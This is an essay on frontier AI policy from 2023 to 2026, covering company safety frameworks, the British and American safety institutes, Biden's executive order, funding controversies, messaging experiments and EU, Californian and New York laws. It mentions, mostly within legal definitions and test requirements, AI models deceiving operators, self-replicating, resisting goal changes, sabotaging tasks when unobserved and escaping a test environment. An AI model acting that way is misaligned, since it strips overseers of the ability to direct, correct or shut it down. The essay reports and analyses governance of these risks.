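Critics object that the companies write these rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines the language of 75 public documents on safety from three chatbot companies. It finds that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, leaving unclear who would answer for a failure. They present internal committees as the means of oversight and call for regulation only selectively. The study is useful evidence of how the companies want to be seen, but published language cannot show whether a particular safeguard works.

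A more concrete weakness is that companies can amend their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its late change on insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its protections stricter than the competitor's. Still, a threshold that a company can relax when a rival ignores it gives less protection in a race, the situation OpenAI had worried about in its Charter.

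Defenders of the frameworks reply that only the companies could have written the rules in 2023. Governments had few people who knew how to test these models, and a law passed then might have entrenched bad tests. Publication also allows outsiders to catch a company breaking or weakening its own rule, as Greenblatt did. This reply justified the frameworks as a beginning, but it became less convincing once government institutes could test models themselves. By the end of 2025, both the European Union and California had adopted laws requiring the largest developers to write and publish safety policies of this kind.

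The frameworks also differ widely in quality. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, it credited only Anthropic with a trial measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It recorded none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run such a trial on GPT-4 with a hundred participants in early 2024, so the institute was presumably counting only trials of more recent models. Even counting OpenAI's trial, few companies were collecting the kind of evidence their thresholds required.

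*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Hardly any company quantified the risk it would accept or specified a capability at which it would pause development. Companies may do more than they write down, and aviation or nuclear power may be a poor standard for a technology this new, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. But a company could reach 52 percent just by copying the best practices already found among the twelve frameworks, according to the paper's calculations.

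## From warnings of extinction to state institutes, 2023 to 2024

At the beginning of 2023, no government had an organisation for testing frontier models. By the end of the year, Britain had founded one and the United States had announced another. During the year, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain had set aside the money for its institute before the statement appeared, so the statement could not have prompted that funding.

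### The British taskforce and its first purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, British ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The announcement was part of the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of foreign and defence strategy that RUSI's *How Refreshing* dates to 13 March 2023. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

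On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they promised to spend it on foundation model infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and hoped that wide adoption would raise productivity. The AI Council, a group of outside expert advisers, also pressed for more national capability in foundation models. Ministers mentioned safety repeatedly in April, but mostly as a condition for public trust and therefore for adoption, and they did not mention extinction or loss of control.

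Ministers must have known of such fears. IBTimes UK's report on the grant, *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce*, mentioned both the open letter and worries about the future of civilisation. GO-Science, the government's science office, also began research in April for a paper on frontier AI and had consulted more than fifty experts by September. But the taskforce predated the open letter, and ministers made an economic case for the £100 million. The extinction statement cannot have led to that budget, because it came five weeks after the grant was announced.

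### The turn to frontier risk

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which was now meant to improve public services and advance approaches to AI safety.

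The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement six days later. All three executives had signed it, so they may have brought the idea to Downing Street themselves. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leaders from Meta. The signatories asked for no particular law, budget or institution, so the statement could give officials a reason to act but little guidance on what to do.

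Sunak announced an AI safety summit in early June, around the time of his first trip to the White House as prime minister. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" after the statement, though they were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April against a race to build "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus, and companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

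When Hogarth arrived, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had joined in April with three years of experience. Hogarth wrote in the UK government's progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience by 7 September. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October. These totals do not show how many people he had hired, but the department had gone from one researcher to a team able to run tests.

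The government renamed the organisation the Frontier AI Taskforce on the day of the September report. Hogarth's examples were models that might help people break into computers or work with dangerous biology. Later that month, Donelan told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). She also said its teams would still strengthen British AI capability and develop uses for the public sector, so at that point the government had added a safety mission without dropping the economic one.

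### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The week before, Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that critics had complained about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" agenda. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that frontier models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Participating governments also agreed to a shared report, led by Bengio, on the science of AI risk. It became the *International AI Safety Report*.

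Sunak announced that companies would let governments test new models before release, but *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found that the plan had few details. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) described the meeting as a major diplomatic breakthrough that had come nowhere near solving every policy problem. That assessment seems fair, because rivals had acknowledged a common danger but companies had kept the right to release their models.

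On the second day, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing safety research and sharing information. Evaluators would look at four subjects:

- abilities that help people misuse a model, for example in cybercrime or biology
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
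- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself without help

The institute was not a regulator, and it could not declare a model safe or decide whether a company released one. It depended on companies for access to their models, and three years later it still had no legal power to demand them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

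Under the founding paper, the institute kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department took back the search for new public-sector uses and the work on British capability. Yet ministers cited the original £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, although in April they had promised to spend the same sum on infrastructure and procurement. Neither document divides the money between testing and the work that returned to the department, so the exact amount that moved is unknown.

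Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The new framing redirected an existing budget and, because this promise came after the turn to frontier risk, may also have helped to create the budgets for later years.

### Voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

In Washington, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May 2023. On 21 July, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have employees and outside experts test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.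 Some of the companies already did much of this, and the government had no new power to punish a company that stopped.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order covered far more than catastrophic risk. AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists competition, privacy, discrimination and job disruption alongside safety and security. Many of these concerns came from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

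The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" reflects the fear of losing control. It covers models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

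Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster counted if its machines shared a data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations of a reportable training run. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, it would take about 29 days. GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many operations, by outside estimates, so the government was preparing for models that did not yet exist.

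An executive order cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not granted, so Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Critics doubted that Congress had meant the act to cover the routine supervision of AI companies, but no court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation left the underlying statutes in place, so a later president could try to use them again.

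| Duty or promise | Legal basis | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report large models, clusters and test results | Defense Production Act | The duty under the order ended; the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but not finished it |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The instruction ended; a rule proposed in January 2024 never took effect |
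| Federal agencies control risks in their own use of AI | Laws of 2020 and 2022 on government AI, together with the order | The White House guidance stayed until a replacement in April 2025 |
| Government scientists write testing guidelines | The standards agency's existing mandate | The instruction ended; published guidelines remained available and voluntary |
| Companies keep the July 2023 commitments | None | No direct effect, because the promises did not depend on the order |

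The largest training runs probably didn't pass the threshold until 2025, so the reporting duty may have applied to few or no finished models before it ended. However, companies also had to report planned training.

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Biden's order gave NIST testing tasks but did not name an institute. In March 2024, Congress passed a law that cut NIST's overall budget but allowed it to spend up to $10 million on the institute, less than a tenth of the initial British sum. In August, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. By December, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company. As in Britain, the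 companies took part voluntarily.

### Advisers and recruits

Governments needed outsiders because they had so few experts of their own. In his September report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get the regulation of AI right. Hogarth recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. His official partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and ARC Evals, which had helped companies develop their safety frameworks. Haas expects expert networks to gain influence through appointments like these.

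The taskforce's first seven advisers included the AI researchers Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the parent organisation of ARC Evals. Three other advisers came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The presence of these security advisers may help explain why the taskforce's public examples were more about hackers and biological threats than about machines escaping control.

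British critics saw a conflict of interest. Byline Times (2023) reported that Christiano was working for OpenAI in 2017 when it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that he also served as a technical adviser. The department did not tell the newspaper whether he kept a financial interest in OpenAI. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, objected that Hassabis had invested in the company co-founded by Matt Clifford, another adviser and one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. These links gave some advisers access and possible motives, but they do not show that anyone changed a particular decision to benefit a company.

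The government took some precautions. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, and the Treasury applied its usual controls to the taskforce's spending. Sunak's later work for Anthropic revived the suspicion. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the summit in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), but found that he had met the company only in a group in May 2023 and possibly at other large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, though it accepted that his policies might have benefited the company.

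The US government also recruited from the same small circle. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. The Daily Beast described the appointment as part of a pattern of influence by effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and often prioritises catastrophic risks. Christiano's technical work also made him an obvious choice for a testing institute. Many of the people who had studied dangerous model behaviour did so because they worried about catastrophe, so a government hiring for expertise would also have brought in some of their beliefs.

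### The dispute over funded fellows

The charge that donors bought influence in Washington became prominent in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely finance Open Philanthropy. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

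Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that these fellows and other grantees would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had links to two of those leading companies through its 2017 grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests.

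Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or assign fellows to offices. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said new rules would place the heaviest costs on OpenAI and Anthropic, and denied that the group or its grantees acted for financial gain. Both men pointed out that other non-profits also paid for congressional fellows, which a 1970 law allows. Several senators' offices said that elected members made the decisions. Horizon listed placements on its website, although Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert. The disclosure was incomplete, since visitors to an office would not necessarily know who had paid the person advising it.

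The documents support parts of both accounts. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. In its August 2022 programme description, it welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote in an email on 19 April 2023 that he had shared a detailed licensing plan with about forty congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risks. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email, said the plan was unfinished and denied that funders could affect RAND's conclusions.

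This is stronger evidence of money, access and an organised attempt to persuade than of success. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it strengthened a fear he already had. Congress did not pass the licensing law that Alstott, Altman and several think-tank researchers supported. The companies also disagreed about licensing, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed because it looked like "picking winners".

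The executive order is a more serious case. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeats a Politico report that RAND helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND replied that its purpose was to conduct and share research. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to ask what RAND had done. If the report is correct, an organisation with Open Philanthropy grants helped write the part of the order closest to the donors' concerns. But Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House, so officials might have consulted them even without the grants.

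The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* renewed the charge after Biden left office. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a broader claim by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped American opinion. Sacks cited polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in media, politics and job markets, so the gap cannot show what effect the grants had. Sacks would need to show that opinion changed where the money was spent and not in similar places without it.

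AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also criticises this funding, arguing that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Sacks, by contrast, thinks the donors turned the public against the industry. Grants to people with catastrophic concerns therefore cannot show on their own whether donors were promoting the companies' interests or working against them.

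### The four tests in London and Washington

Warnings about frontier AI came before the decisions that reorganised the British taskforce, but its first £100 million could not have been a response to the extinction statement, which came later. In the United States, the warnings came before all the main measures. Alstott's licensing plan also predated the statement, so at least one proposal was ready when ChatGPT made politicians pay attention, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. But the reporting rule was much weaker than a licence, and it is unclear how far its drafters were adapting his plan.

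Some participants used the narrative while making or defending decisions. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in the speech announcing the institute on 26 October 2023, although he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger. Biden's order included evasion of human control in a legal definition. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI had also given the president more to worry about. The private records that could confirm these public accounts are still closed. British government papers from 2023 will normally reach the National Archives after about twenty years, and the public can begin to request Biden's presidential records in 2030.

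The release of ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the timing. Donelan called it a "Sputnik moment", and *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) also places the Downing Street meeting in its aftermath. A popular product could easily have led ministers to fund computing and public-sector pilots even if no one had argued that AI could cause extinction. ChatGPT's popularity explains less well why they later paid researchers to test whether models could deceive people or copy themselves. ChatGPT was also available in France and Germany, but neither country founded such an institute in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Google DeepMind is based in London and Britain had more of these researchers to recruit.

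Diplomatic ambition probably explains much of the summit. In April, before it gave the taskforce a safety focus, Sunak's government already wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, counts the attendance of Harris and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen among the prime minister's successes. Frontier safety also gave Britain a subject on which the European Union, then finishing its AI Act, had not already taken the lead. The government's decisions to hire researchers before the summit and promise years of funding afterwards suggest that it wanted more than prestige, although a permanent institute could bring prestige too.

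Company lobbying is harder to separate from the narrative, since the heads of three laboratories had signed the statement. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful, and leading firms might have expected strict rules to keep out competitors. The companies kept much of their freedom, as neither institute could demand a model or block its release. Lobbying may explain those limits better than it explains why governments created the institutes, because the companies could have kept even more freedom without government testers.

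The evidence is mixed on whether governments gave anything up for these measures and whether the measures lasted. Britain moved scarce researchers and at least part of a budget towards testing, but nobody has shown which public-service projects lost money as a result. Biden used a legal power to make companies report plans they might have preferred to keep secret, but his successor cancelled the duty in less than fifteen months. The American institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because it did not depend on it. But its first $10 million covered only the 2024 fiscal year, so NIST had to seek money for it again.

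## Framing experiments and frontier AI laws, 2021 to 2026

Nobody can closely trace how officials weighed the warnings about AI until governments open their papers from 2023. Researchers have also run experiments in which randomly chosen groups receive different accounts of AI, so a sizeable difference in their responses probably comes from the accounts. These experiments have measured attention, opinion and small acts such as signing a petition, but not lawmaking. The best evidence on lawmaking is in the laws and their abandoned drafts, because legislators had to define the danger in words and numbers.

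### Stories sent to legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories attract lawmakers' attention as effectively as expert information does. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. According to The Living Library, one story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition misidentified him.

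The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the linked material, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The competitive and ethical versions did equally well. Offices responded more in states with more professional legislatures and less experience with AI policy.

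The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a busy office to look at a technical subject. But the stories that The Living Library describes are about a present harm and a race between states, so we can learn little from them about how legislators respond to warnings of extinction.

### Extinction and other worries

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as one of several complaints that concern about distant risks was displacing concern about present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans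 for the third.

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

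On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third could easily be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

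One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of those tests would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. It was not reproduced in the larger third experiment, where ratings were 0.11 points higher, a statistically insignificant difference.

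Reading about extinction probably does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least not straight away. But participants could give every danger a high score, whereas legislatures have limited time to debate and grant-makers have limited money. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

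*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and the few who join a campaign. It is a funding proposal by the director of the Social Change Lab, a British research organisation. In its trial, published in March 2026, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act.

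Environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index of mobilisation, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm, so the scores rank the harms but do not show that environmental damage mobilised seven times as many people as extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total covers the whole trial and includes people who would have signed anyway.

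Campaigners have found much the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The team came from campaigning and policy organisations that want stronger AI rules, so it had a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also an interest in recommending a new kind of campaign.

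The two themes may work better together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a narrative appealed to both conservatives and liberals when it began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then turned to future catastrophes. The findings come from focus groups in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. Without random assignment, the findings cannot show which part of the narrative persuaded anyone.

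### The distance from a click to a statute

A click shows that someone in a legislator's office was curious, possibly an aide. Legislators who oppose regulation have as much reason to read about it as those who support it. For the click to contribute to a law, a member must sponsor a bill, a committee must take it up, both chambers must pass it and a governor must sign it. Lobbyists can change the text at each stage.

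Some experiments come closer to lawmaking by studying legislators themselves. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. Co-sponsorship is a public position but not a vote. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about childcare on state legislators and found that stories can repel the people they are meant to persuade. Stories about AI risk could produce the same reaction, because AI regulation also has many opponents.

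Stated concern is even weaker evidence, because people can worry about a subject without ranking it above others. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, but people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, measured signatures on Change.org petitions and found considerable demand for government action. According to its subtitle, politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation.

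Party and the economy also matter when legislators vote. In American states, Democrats and liberals are more likely to support consumer protection rules for AI, and states pass less AI policy when unemployment and inflation rise. Legislators who click on a moving story might still vote with their party.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and imposing duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those later used in ChatGPT.

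In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of all foundation models identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, to protect European developers, including the French company Mistral. Under the December compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must provide some documentation, but only those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must test for dangers and reduce them.

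The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble lists weapons, cyberattacks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", bias and disinformation among these risks. The legal term therefore covers most of the competing narratives about AI risk.

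They also needed a way to tell which models the term covered. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was just below the estimated total for GPT-4, then the best model, while President Biden's order set its threshold well above GPT-4's total. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

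The Act left the details to a code of practice that companies could sign to show compliance. Independent experts drafted it with comments from hundreds of organisations. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and one of his deputies was Nitarshan Rajkumar, formerly of the British technology department. Members of the expert network around the Bletchley summit therefore helped draft the EU's code, as Haas's account of such networks would predict.

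The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.

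The drafts included loss of control from the start. Large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first draft, of November 2024, but by the third draft, of March 2025, it had become an additional risk for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that discrimination does not qualify as one.

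### What a developer above the threshold owes

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to produce a prediction and four to adjust the parameters. The total is about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the 10^26 used in American laws.

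The company can make this calculation before training begins, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the code, it has four weeks from the notification to finalise a safety and security framework, similar to those that companies already wrote voluntarily. It must then give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

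The company then tests the model. For biological weapons, it might run an uplift trial like Anthropic's. For loss of control, it also has to test the model's tendencies, for example by checking whether the model sabotages a task when it appears to be unobserved. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

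By the time it releases the model, the company must normally give the AI Office a report on the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Like all developers of general-purpose models, it must also keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

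After release, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights or property.

The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the code sets no common threshold for loss of control. That risk is hard to measure, which left companies' own rules vague, and the same difficulty now affects European law.

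### "Catastrophic risk" in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and similar destruction by a model acting with little human oversight.

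The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

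Legislators weakened the bill in August. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before harm occurred or was imminent. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection is close to the view that harm depends mainly on how people use AI. Newsom had also heard months of opposition from technology companies and members of Congress, so it is uncertain how much his stated reason mattered.

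Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and some outside checks. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to bring it closer to these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

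SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last category resembles the wording on human control in Biden's revoked executive order.

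Under the law, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. Wiener's July draft also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final version omitted them.

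The definition of an incident covers loss of control only narrowly. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If it breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer has to report it only if another clause applies, such as the one on models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many warning signs that worry safety researchers could therefore go unreported.

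### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, having already removed outside audits from the bill. The version it passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would have allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

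The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

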